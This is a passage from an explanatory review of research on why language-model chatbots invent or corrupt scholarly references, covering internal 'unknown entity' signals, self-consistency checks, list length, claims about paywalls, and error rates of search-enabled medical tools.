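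Researchers found one signal that was active almost only for known items, such as "Michael Jordan", and another that was active almost only for unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The signals worked for all four kinds of item, so they don't simply track topics such as sport or film.

The unknown signal also affects whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened it in the smaller Gemma 2, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items and even a question about a famous player. Removing the signal from the weights sharply reduced refusals. The researchers had found both signals in the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions. The later chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed.

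But the model doesn't report the signal reliably. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a chat version of Gemma had answered instead of declining, and found a signal that was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the signal was stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same signal responds to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

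*H-Neurons* (2025) likewise reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. Neither study was about references, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for such signals in references on computer science topics. They took references written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, fed them back into the model, and trained a simple detector for each part of the reference. The detectors scored between 81% and 92% on the measure just described.

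A detector trained on one part of a reference scored only 46% to 59% on the other parts, which is close to useless. For example, a sign that the authors are wrong is almost no help in judging the title. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single internal mark for "this reference is false". The detectors were also applied to text the model had already written, so they don't show that a warning was available before it began writing.

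Chen and colleagues improved the references slightly by switching off a few neurons. Switching off 224 neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off 78 others raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Each test used only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references.

### Asking the same model again

Users can't see a chatbot's internal signals, but they can repeat a question. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether invented papers could be identified from a model's answers. They asked six models to each list five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if an exact search on Bing found it. By that rule, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and the version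 of ChatGPT they tested invented 59.6%.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without search, in two ways:

- The *direct* question was whether the paper exists. They asked it ten times and counted the share of "yes" answers.
- The *indirect* question was who wrote the paper. They asked it three times in separate sessions and had the model rate how far the lists of authors overlapped.

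The indirect question is based on how detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. For one title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model answered yes when asked directly whether the paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model gave Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

When a paper was real, the models tended to name the same authors each time. Given one real and one invented title, the indirect question identified the real one about 88% of the time with GPT-4, and the best direct question did equally well. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. The smallest Llama 2 did worst, and neither kind of question helped much with it.

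The check fails when an invented title has an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented aspirin trial might pass the same way if the model named McNeil each time. The check also rejects some real papers, because a model may have learned a paper's title but not its authors. In Chen's tests, models got the author list wrong more often than any other part of a reference.

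Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. "Know" here means only that the weights contain information that separates real from invented papers much better than chance, and that some of this information becomes visible when someone compares several answers. No single answer contains that comparison, and a model that confirms an invented paper's existence isn't using the information when it replies. The conclusion therefore doesn't justify saying that the model realises the paper is fake and cites it anyway.

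Agrawal and colleagues point out that if the model already has the information, better ways of producing answers could reduce invention without retraining. Kalai's team tried one such method in the *Nature* version of their paper. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its score with a penalty of one point per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who judges a model by accuracy alone would therefore reject this method, even though it makes the models more trustworthy.

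### What the request asks for

A request for references invites the model to answer with references. Naser found that models gave no formal citations unless the prompt asked for them. Telling a model not to fabricate references doesn't always prevent it, as Grok-4's results in Seifi and Seyfi's test show.

The number of references requested also seems to matter. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and four other search tools between August 2025 and January 2026. All four topics concerned cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the two sides of a failing heart. ChatGPT-5 could search the web, and the researchers gave it four differently worded prompts per topic, each asking for ten references with DOIs. None of the references was invented. A few had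 errors in the title, authors or DOI, but the researchers could still find the article.

For each topic, they then asked ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies as a published systematic review had included. This time 10 of the 59 references (17%) were untraceable, and all 10 came after the eleventh item in their lists.

| Topic | References requested | Places after the eleventh | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
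| A: established, broad | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| B: established, specific | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| C: emerging, broad | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| D: emerging, specific | 12 | 1 | 1 |

In the longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented none of the first 11 references on any topic, but it invented 10 of the 15 after that. Nearly all of these were on a single topic, so inventions don't generally start after the eleventh reference.

Di Febo and colleagues suggest that a model starts inventing references when a user asks for more than the number of suitable studies. That can't be quite right for topic C, because the systematic review had found 22 suitable studies. More likely, ChatGPT-5 used up the studies its search had found and filled the remaining places from memory. This would fit the grading argument, since a model that has learned to guess would also tend to guess when a search finds too few studies.

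The longer requests also excluded reviews and set a latest publication date, which made suitable papers harder to find. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so another run might have produced a different number of invented references.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of list length better, although their models could not search. They asked nine downloadable models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, about 108,000 references in all. The share of correct titles fell in every model as the lists grew longer. For Mistral Small it was 52.7% with 5 references, 42.5% with 10 and 34.1% with 15. Accuracy was highest for the first two references and then dropped sharply, which suggests that the models listed first the papers they had learned best. The models also had to fill in a fixed form with a title, authors, journal or conference, year and DOI for each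 reference, which made it hard to reply that they had no more.

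## Whether missing and copyright-restricted sources make invention more likely

A model that keeps listing references after it runs out of papers it has learned is likely to invent some. Several medical authors blame this shortage partly on paywalls, which block models' access to much of the literature.

In *Citation Accuracy Challenges Posed by Large Language Models*, a letter to *JMIR Medical Education*, Zhang and Zhao (2025) argue that most models can't access subscription databases and so rely solely on open-access sources, which anyone can read for free. As a result, they write, models cite only open-access journals and may leave out more important research. Taken literally, this explains why a model omits real papers, but not why it makes up others. Zhang and Zhao nevertheless list it first among the reasons for models' citation problems, in which they include fictional references.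 Their source is a December 2019 comparison of subscription and open-access journals, which predates ChatGPT's release by almost three years.

In *Authors' Reply*, Temsah, Al-Eyadhy and colleagues (2025) attributed fictitious references largely to restricted access to subscription databases and to the probabilistic way models generate text. They cited the scoring study by Aljamaan and colleagues, on which Temsah also worked, but that score doesn't record whether an article is open access. They suggested that major publishers train their own models only on verified literature, and expected every reference from such a model to be accurate. Kalai and Vempala's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since it implies that a calibrated model will make errors even when its training text contains none.

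Neither letter tests the claim, and *Peer-reviewed by human experts* (Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't either. For that study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and wrote a review of cross-education, the effect by which training one limb also strengthens the other. Of the review's 62 references, 52 came from free sources, and the experts who read it found that it left out landmark papers from subscription journals. They also found inaccurate and duplicated references, but they described no invented article, and they didn't repeat the search with a library subscription. One of the missing landmark experiments, from 2011, has a PubMed Central number in Morrone and colleagues' reference list, so a free copy exists and a paywall can't easily explain the omission.

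### Kinds of missing source

A source can be missing for several reasons, and a subscription would help with only some of them.

Users may ask for a study that doesn't exist. Alkaissi and McFarlane, for example, knew of no published report of liver disease in late-onset Pompe disease when they asked ChatGPT to write about it. If a user asks for a reference to such a report, the right answer is that there is none. A model that gives a reference anyway has to invent it or cite something unsuitable, even if it has access to every publisher's archive.

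The study may have come out after the model's training data ended, in which case the model learned nothing about it, whether or not it was free to read. A model without search may then put a recent year on an older or invented paper, much as ChatGPT did when the same two doctors asked for newer work on homocysteine.

The model may also have learned only part of a study's reference if the study appears just once or twice in the training data.

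Copyright can also keep an article's full text out of the training data, either because the article is behind a paywall or because it is free to read under a licence that restricts what software can do with it. Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, found that licences barring commercial use or adapted versions cover about a third of open-access articles. Without the full text, a model can't learn findings that appear only in the body of the article, so it may fail to connect a claim with the paper that supports it. If many articles' reference lists are also missing, the papers they cite appear less often in the training data. A paywall could therefore make a model worse at citing papers that are free to read. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

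Finally, a website may block automated visitors, which matters only when the model can search. If the search then returns too few papers, the model may fill the rest of the reference list from memory, as ChatGPT-5 probably did for Di Febo and colleagues.

### What a paywall leaves open

The main objection to the claim that copyright restrictions make invented references more likely is that a paywall doesn't hide an article's reference. PubMed shows anyone the title, authors, journal, date and PMID of a subscription article, often with the abstract. A model trained on PubMed's records would have the correct reference for every paywalled article among them in its training data, but outsiders can't tell how many of these records a given model was trained on.

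Free articles also contain references to paywalled papers. Hook counted how often this happens, using a database owned by his employer, Digital Science. It covered 124 million journal articles published since 1945, and he classed 86.5 million of them as subscription articles.

| Subscription articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited by at least one open-access article | 44% |
| Cited only by other subscription articles | 14% |
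| Never cited | 41% |

About three quarters of cited subscription articles are in the reference list of at least one open-access article. The median wait for a first open-access citation fell from 13 years for subscription articles from 1990 to one year for those from 2020. Never-cited articles are harder for a model to learn, but they would rarely be mentioned even if they were free.

Paywalls do not seem to be the main cause of invention, because models also do poorly with papers that are free to read. Computer scientists post much of their work on free preprint servers, yet GPT-4.1 got only 15 of 100 computer science references completely right in Niimi's test. Thelwall found that ChatGPT 4o-mini recognised far fewer articles from the open-access journal *PLoS One* than from *Physical Review B*, a subscription journal, although many physicists also post free preprints.

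A paywall hides much of what a paper found. Hook gives the example of a 2000 physics paper by Smith and others on the first material with two unusual electromagnetic properties at once. Early open-access articles that cited it named the main result but left out details such as the frequency band. Two articles from 2005 credited it with demonstrating negative refraction, which a different paper reported in 2001. A model that had learned about the paper only from how other articles described it could give a correct reference for a claim the paper doesn't support. In medicine, too, such second-hand knowledge seems more likely to produce unsupported citations than fabricated references.

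### Naser's audit of ten models

In Naser's audit, most of the references that models got right were to open-access papers. This figure seems to favour the paywall claim more than any other.

Naser tested ten models without search, on about 25 topics in each of four fields: biomedicine, structural engineering, climate and environmental science, and artificial intelligence with language processing. The biomedical topics included antibiotic resistance and blood tests for early cancer. Each prompt asked for at least eight papers, with full title, authors, journal or conference, and year, and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. Half the prompts asked for the most important papers on the topic ("seminal" requests) and half for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent" requests). Naser ran each prompt three times per model.

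Software extracted 69,557 citations from the answers and looked for them in the Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar databases. It confirmed 40,529 and labelled the other 29,028, or 42%, as hallucinated.

| Model | Hallucinated, strict threshold | Hallucinated, looser threshold | Open access among confirmed citations | Median times cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 91.8% | 1,036 |
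| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% | 90.0% | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 85.8% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 86.5% | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | 77.5% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 78.4% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 83.1% | 731 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% | 83.9% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 77.3% | 362 |

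Under the strict threshold, the rate was lowest for artificial intelligence (26.6%), followed by biomedicine (39.4%), climate and environmental science (41.8%) and structural engineering (50.1%). Naser points out that research on artificial intelligence appears widely on preprint servers and technical blogs, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This fits the paywall claim, but Naser adds that these journals also have fewer readers and leave fewer traces online, which could produce the same result without any paywall.

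All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers (74.1% hallucinated) than for seminal ones (55.0%). If paywalls made invention more likely, the models should have done better on recent papers, which are more often free. Hook found that 61% of articles published in 2025 were open access, compared with 30% of all articles published since 1945. Naser attributes the models' worse results to recent papers coming out after the training data ended or appearing in too few documents for the models to have learned them.

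### Why the open-access figure proves little

In Naser's study, 77% to 92% of confirmed citations, depending on the model, were to open-access papers. Naser compares this with 50% to 55% for the literature as a whole, without giving a source. That figure may be too high for the confirmed papers, which were almost 12 years old on average. According to Hook, the open-access share of a single year's articles did not pass half until 2020. Hook's strict definition leaves out articles that are free on the publisher's site but have no open licence, and counting those raises the share for all articles since 1945 from 30% to 40%. By either count, open-access papers are heavily over-represented among the models' confirmed citations. Chelli and colleagues also noticed an open-access bias in their shoulder study. The other 8% to 23% of Naser's confirmed citations were to papers that are not open access,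 so models don't cite only open-access work, contrary to what Zhang and Zhao supposed.

The comparison provides little evidence about invention because it covers only papers that exist, and a made-up article is neither free nor paywalled. To link invention with paywalls, Naser would have needed to know which real paper each request called for and whether models invented references more often when that paper was paywalled.

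The effect of open access is also hard to separate from that of fame. The median confirmed paper had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, whereas Naser puts the typical paper in these fields at 50 to 100. Famous papers tend to have free copies, and free papers may attract more citations. In the table above, hallucination rates are lower for models with a higher open-access share (the correlation is about −0.88) and for models whose confirmed papers have more citations (about −0.74). The open-access share and the citation count also rise together (0.80). Ten models are too few to separate the two effects, and Naser acknowledges that the data don't establish a cause.

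The hallucination rates for recent and seminal requests are both above the overall rate of 42%, which is impossible if these requests produced all the citations. The paper doesn't explain this, but the audit also included a third type of prompt, which had the models pick five papers from a list that Naser supplied. If the totals include those picks, the picks lower the overall rate, and the open-access share partly reflects what was on the lists.

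### What counted as hallucinated

Naser's software gave each citation a score from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to the closest database record:

score = 100 × (0.6 × T + 0.2 × A + 0.2 × Y)

T is the similarity between the titles, A is the overlap between the authors, and Y is the agreement between the years. The software calculates T by dividing the number of words the two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. A citation counted as confirmed if it scored 80 or above, and as hallucinated if it scored lower.

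Most of the citations that failed were close to a real paper. Of those labelled as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, which Naser calls "probably real". Another 31% scored between 50 and 64 ("near misses"), 4.7% between 30 and 49, and 6.0% below 30. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of 75 "probably real" citations, and it classified 71 as genuine. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8% and changes some models' ranks, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from sixth to last. Many of the citations that failed the stricter threshold are corrupted references, as this report uses the term, rather than fabricated ones.

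The looser threshold doesn't separate the two cleanly either, because the formula measures resemblance and many invented references closely resemble real ones. For example, the made-up trial "Effect of Aspirin on Sleep Quality in the Healthy Elderly" resembles the real "Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free Survival in the Healthy Elderly". The titles share 8 of 12 different words (with "Disability-free" as one word), so T is 0.67. With matching authors but the wrong year, the invented trial scores 60, a near miss. If the year also matched, it would score 80 and count as confirmed.

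Naser's finding that models gave no formal citations unless asked is also weaker than it looks. According to the paper's appendix, the control prompt included an instruction not to cite papers, authors or references. The 3,030 answers show that the models followed this instruction, but not whether they would have cited sources if the prompt hadn't mentioned references.

### Misses by medical journal

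In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem at first sight to have found a paywall effect in medicine. They randomly picked ten recent research articles from each of *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each article's abstract to free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and asked each chatbot for ten key related references, with title, year, DOI, PMID and Google Scholar link. A second prompt asked the chatbot to confirm the identifiers and the link. In total, the chatbots produced 2,000 references.

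Each reference got a point for a correct DOI, a correct PMID and a correct Google Scholar link, and another if it appeared in the original article's reference list. Naming the original article earned two points. A reference with no points was a "complete miss". Overall, 47.8% of references were complete misses, with rates ranging from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. Only 624 references had a correct DOI and 372 a correct PMID, despite the second prompt.

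Gao and colleagues didn't test the effect of paywalls, because they didn't record whether the papers the chatbot had to find were free to read. For abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 56.0% of the references were complete misses, significantly more than for *The BMJ*. But the chatbot already had those abstracts in its input, and the references it had to find could come from any journal. The rates of complete misses for *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, which also sell subscriptions, did not differ significantly from *The BMJ*'s.

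Gao and colleagues suggest that the *New England Journal*'s abstracts give a chatbot less information because they are limited to 250 words, compared with 300 for *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* and 350 for *JAMA*. But *JAMA* scored slightly below *The BMJ* despite its higher limit, so length alone doesn't explain the scores. With only ten articles per journal, a few difficult subjects could also account for the difference.

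A complete miss can be a real article, since one with the wrong DOI, PMID and link gets no points unless the original article cites it. The 47.8% therefore doesn't measure the rate of fabricated references.

### A test with and without a library login

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did vary access to articles, though in meteorology. They asked AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles. Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser. Each searched once without a library login and once after a researcher had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

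| Articles found, out of 102 | Without login | With login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |

Logging in clearly helped, both by getting the agents past paywalls and by giving them access to websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles without the login. Codex wasn't blocked and found eight. The test can't separate the effect of a subscription from the effect of getting past such blocks, and each agent ran only once under each condition.

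Full text was also unusually important for this task. 84 of the 102 articles mention the phrase only in passing, so their titles and abstracts would often not include it. By contrast, someone looking for trials of aspirin in older people can usually recognise them from the PubMed record alone.

Most importantly, the test measured how many articles the tools found. When access was poor, the agents returned shorter lists and didn't add invented articles. Without the login, Claude Code reported 15 articles and Codex 42, all among the 102. The agents were told to find as many articles as possible but also to give evidence that each contained the phrase, which may have discouraged guessing. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented article in the initial searches with five tools, although two search reports attached wrong titles to real articles. A search with a sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM,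 did produce one nonexistent article, with the DOI of an unrelated paper, even though the tool had drawn on a list of the right articles in the earlier review's public dataset. The researchers had excluded that search because using the dataset was against instructions.

Paywalls also limit what some research tools can cover. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes an AI research system that searches only open-access literature, and warns that it may miss important work in subscription journals, which is again a problem of omission rather than invention.

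The closest test in medicine found no clear effect of restricted access even on whether chatbots omit a study. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put the questions from 20 new Cochrane systematic reviews of medical treatments to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all with web search, and checked which of the reviews' 442 studies the chatbots named. Of the studies that at least one chatbot found, 56% were open access, compared with 45% of those that none found, a difference that could be due to chance.

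The comparison was then adjusted for publication year, number of participants and citations per year, using the 330 studies with complete data. The odds of being found were 0.90 times as high for open-access studies as for others, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.50, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Each doubling of the number of participants in a trial raised the odds of its being found by 50%.

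Claude also gave 23 citations that matched no real publication, and the other chatbots gave none. Liu, Jin and colleagues didn't examine whether such citations were more common when the relevant studies were behind paywalls.

### Invalid DOIs in ten countries

Another form of the claim is that models invent more references for countries whose research is scarce in the training data. In *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025) asked four models for papers on how people in ten countries look for and use information, a topic in library science. Each prompt named a country and asked for 20 articles with DOIs. The models returned 3,451 of the 4,000 citations requested, and the researchers checked the DOIs against Crossref.

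More than 80% of the DOIs were invalid for some lower-income countries, including India and Bangladesh, compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite came close to 100% for Bangladesh. The choice of model had a somewhat stronger link with invalid DOIs than the country's income level did. (Naser discusses these results but credits them to a different team, Mugaanyi and colleagues, which is a human example of a misattributed finding.)

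An article cited with an invalid DOI may still be real. Kim, Kipchumba and Min didn't check the titles or authors, and they note that journals in poorer countries often lack DOIs. In one Kenyan eye journal, 45% of the references had none. If a real article has no DOI and the prompt requires one, a model that supplies a DOI has to make it up. A DOI registered with another agency could also fail a check against Crossref. But a valid DOI for the wrong article would pass, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than the one reported.

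The study didn't record whether the articles were open access, but its results by date suggest that paywalls aren't the main cause of invalid DOIs. For papers supposedly from high-income and upper-middle-income countries, 45% to 55% of DOIs were invalid up to the 2010s, and 65% to 75% in the 2020s, even though open access was becoming more common. A lack of training data on recent papers is a more likely reason.

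### How far the claim holds

In the broad sense, missing sources probably make invention more likely. The results of Niimi, Thelwall, and Linardon's team support this, as do Naser's for recent work.

The case that copyright and paywalls make invention more likely is much weaker. No study described here shows that a model invents more references when the suitable papers are behind a paywall. Developers all face largely the same paywalls, though some may have bought licences that others lack. Yet fabrication rates differed greatly between models in the test by Topaz and colleagues, and differences in size, training and readiness to decline are more promising explanations.

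Paywalls might still make invention more likely indirectly, by keeping reference lists out of the training data or by leaving a search with too few papers. There is stronger evidence that they cause tools that search to miss relevant work. Temsah and colleagues therefore go well beyond the evidence in saying "largely".

### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train models from scratch on text that the researchers control. They would start with a large set of medical articles for which they had the full text and the right to use it, and divide the articles at random into three groups:

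- For the first group, the training data would include the full text and the PubMed record.
- For the second, they would include only the PubMed record, as if the article were behind a paywall.
- For the third, they would include neither, so that the model could learn of the article only from other papers that cite it.

Random division would spread famous papers evenly across the groups, so open access would no longer be correlated with citation count. The researchers would then give the model claims that are each supported by only one article in the set, ask it for a reference without letting it search, and count fabricated, corrupted and unsupported references separately. They would also need to let the model answer "I don't know" and count those answers.

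If paywalls cause invention directly, the model should fabricate more references for claims from the second group, which lacks full text, than for those from the first. If the rate rises only in the third group, which also lacks records, the cause is the missing record rather than the missing full text. To test the indirect effect, the researchers would train a second set of models on the same articles with all reference lists removed. They would have to repeat the training with different random divisions of the articles, and small models might not behave like the much larger commercial ones.

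A cheaper version could use existing chatbots. Many journals publish both open-access and subscription articles, so researchers could pair one of each from the same journal and year, with similar subjects and citation counts, after checking that the subscription article has no free copy elsewhere. They would then ask the chatbots for a reference to support a finding from each article. Detecting a rise in fabricated references from 20% to 25% would take roughly 1,100 requests for each type of article (at 5% significance and 80% power, treating requests as independent). The paired articles could still differ in other ways, since authors or their funders often choose whether to pay for open access. But this design would measure how often chatbots invent references, which existing comparisons of open and paywalled papers do not.

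## What changes when the model can search

A chatbot that can search doesn't need to have learned a paper to cite it, because it can copy the reference from the search results. This usually makes invented articles rare, but the references can still have other faults, some of them harder to spot.

### From question to reference in five steps

Suppose a healthy 75-year-old asks a chatbot whether to take aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack. The model may answer from memory even though search is turned on. If it does search, a one-sided query such as "aspirin prevents heart attack" might bring up earlier trials in middle-aged people and miss ASPREE, which tested daily aspirin in healthy older adults.

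The way users describe themselves also seems to affect which studies an answer names. Liu, Jin and colleagues opened each question with a line that introduced the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and kept the rest nearly identical. On average, answers to researchers named 42.8% of the studies in the matching Cochrane review, compared with 36.1% for patients. The difference may have come from the model's search queries or from its later choice of which studies to mention.

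The search engine returns a ranked list of results, which may leave out the best study or include outdated and faulty pages. If one of those pages contains a fabricated reference, the model may copy it exactly. The cited article doesn't exist, but the answer agrees with the page the model was given, so it isn't a hallucination by Ji's definition.

The model then reads the results, often only in part. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up, in which software cuts the source texts into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector. The software also turns the question into a vector and fetches the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. A chunk may lack the sentence that qualifies it. In the dexamethasone trial by Horby and colleagues, for example, the overall death rates might be in one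 chunk and the results for patients who needed no oxygen in another. A model that receives only the first chunk can't tell from it that those patients didn't benefit.

The model's weights still influence every token of the answer, so details from training can get mixed in with details from the search results. Models can also exaggerate findings, with or without search. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, both GPT and Gemini often described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini tended to present early-phase results as if they had already set the standard of care.

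Finally, the system attaches references to the claims. In some systems the model writes out each reference, including the PMID, so it can swap two numbers or make up one that the search didn't return. In others the model writes only a short marker, such as a record's position in the search results, and ordinary software replaces the marker with the stored title, authors and PMID. That rules out invented articles as long as the database is sound, but the model can still put the marker after the wrong sentence. A system can also add references in a separate pass, after the model has written the answer. *MedCite (2025)*, a framework for building and testing such systems on medical tasks, reports that these design choices significantly affect citation quality.

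### Fewer inventions, more wrong PMIDs

When a model can't search, every faulty reference it gives is an extrinsic error. Search makes more of the errors intrinsic, because the model can now misreport something in its input. It can still make extrinsic errors if it skips the search, runs out of results or fills in a detail that the results lack.

According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology topics with web search on, for an audit posted on the preprint server medRxiv in August 2026. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews had about 30 references each, so a reader could expect three or four faulty ones in a review from GPT-5.5 and about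 nine in one from Claude or Gemini.

In 77% of the faulty references, the PMID was valid but led to a different article. Only 0.6% were fabricated. Yesil Science gives the 0.6% as a share of the errors, which would mean 6 to 14 invented references. If it was a share of all references, there were about 48. Either way, the models invented fewer than one reference in 100.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of the references it gave Topaz's team. The tasks differed, but search probably accounts for much of the drop.

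It is less clear whether the wrong PMIDs are intrinsic errors. A journal's own web page may give only the DOI, and the model may then have filled in the PMID from memory. Finding out how often that happened would require a log of what each search returned.

Wrong details were much less common in the test by Liu, Jin and colleagues, who found them in 3.0% of 7,676 citations. The rate was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's 23 untraceable citations were less than 1% of its total.

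Both studies tested GPT-5.5, and its error rate was 1.5% on the Cochrane questions but 11.5% in the cardiology reviews. The form of the references probably explains much of the difference. Liu, Jin and colleagues asked for a list of primary studies without specifying a format, so a trial's name or a link was enough. The cardiology references evidently included PMIDs, which added another detail that could be wrong.

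The error rate in the cardiology reviews did not differ significantly between topics with a large literature and those with a small one (p = 0.052). But the result only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so a real difference is quite possible, and Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that popular topics are just as prone to errors. Still, it would make sense if the link with topic size were weaker here than in the test by Linardon's team, because a model that can look papers up depends less on how often they appeared in its training data.

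### Tools that invented few or no references

The best results on whether cited references exist come from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that uses retrieval and is open only to healthcare providers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the chatbot's answers to 150 standardised prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, though they found attribution errors in three abstracts. By a common rule of thumb, zero cases in 4,979 means the true fabrication rate is probably below 3/4,979, or about 0.06%, at least for prompts like these. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

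A smaller test gave the same result. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested OpenEvidence and four general chatbots on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations as fabricated, 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33, and 4 of Zhipu Qingyan's 17. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations, but 34 of its 40 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it.

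General chatbots can also avoid inventing references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) asked nine chatbots six questions that patients typically ask about surgery, such as the risks of gallbladder removal. On 20 August 2025, they asked each question once unchanged and once with "Please provide references" added. The 108 answers contained 1,249 references.

| Chatbot | References per answer, not requested | References per answer, requested | Hallucinated, when requested |
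|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 0% |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 0% |
| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0% |

The four chatbots with hallucinated references are the same four that gave no references until asked. The other five may have searched by default and listed what they found, while Grok 3 and the DeepSeek models may have written references from memory. This is only a guess, because the methods section doesn't record which chatbots searched. ChatGPT-5 fits this explanation less well, since nearly all of its references were real.

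Sidhu and colleagues also counted irrelevant references as hallucinated, so the 34% reported for Grok 3 may include real ones. Some references were certainly invented, including articles with plausible titles and made-up web addresses at well-known institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. The three highest rates are each based on fewer than 30 references.

### Tools that still invented some

Ettien and colleagues, the librarians who compared six chat tools with PubMed, also found no invented citations from OpenEvidence, but every other tool produced some. The AI search engine Perplexity invented 3% of its citations, Claude 27%, Copilot 42%, Gemini 63% and ChatGPT 71%. Each librarian made two requests, one for articles on teach-back, in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words before going home, and one for articles on low-bacteria diets and their effect on sepsis or length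 of hospital stay. The librarians followed each request with others for "additional" articles.

When the librarians asked Perplexity about teach-back, it invented no citations in its first answers but invented three after they asked for more. Similarly, Di Febo and colleagues found invented references in ChatGPT-5's lists only after the eleventh reference.

The librarians' simple PubMed searches returned only real articles, but many were off topic. To find one relevant article, a user would have had to look through 3.3 results from PubMed, compared with 1.0 from OpenEvidence and 6.2 from ChatGPT, including the references it invented. The librarians mostly used free 2024 versions of the AI tools, and the paper doesn't record which tools searched the web for each answer.

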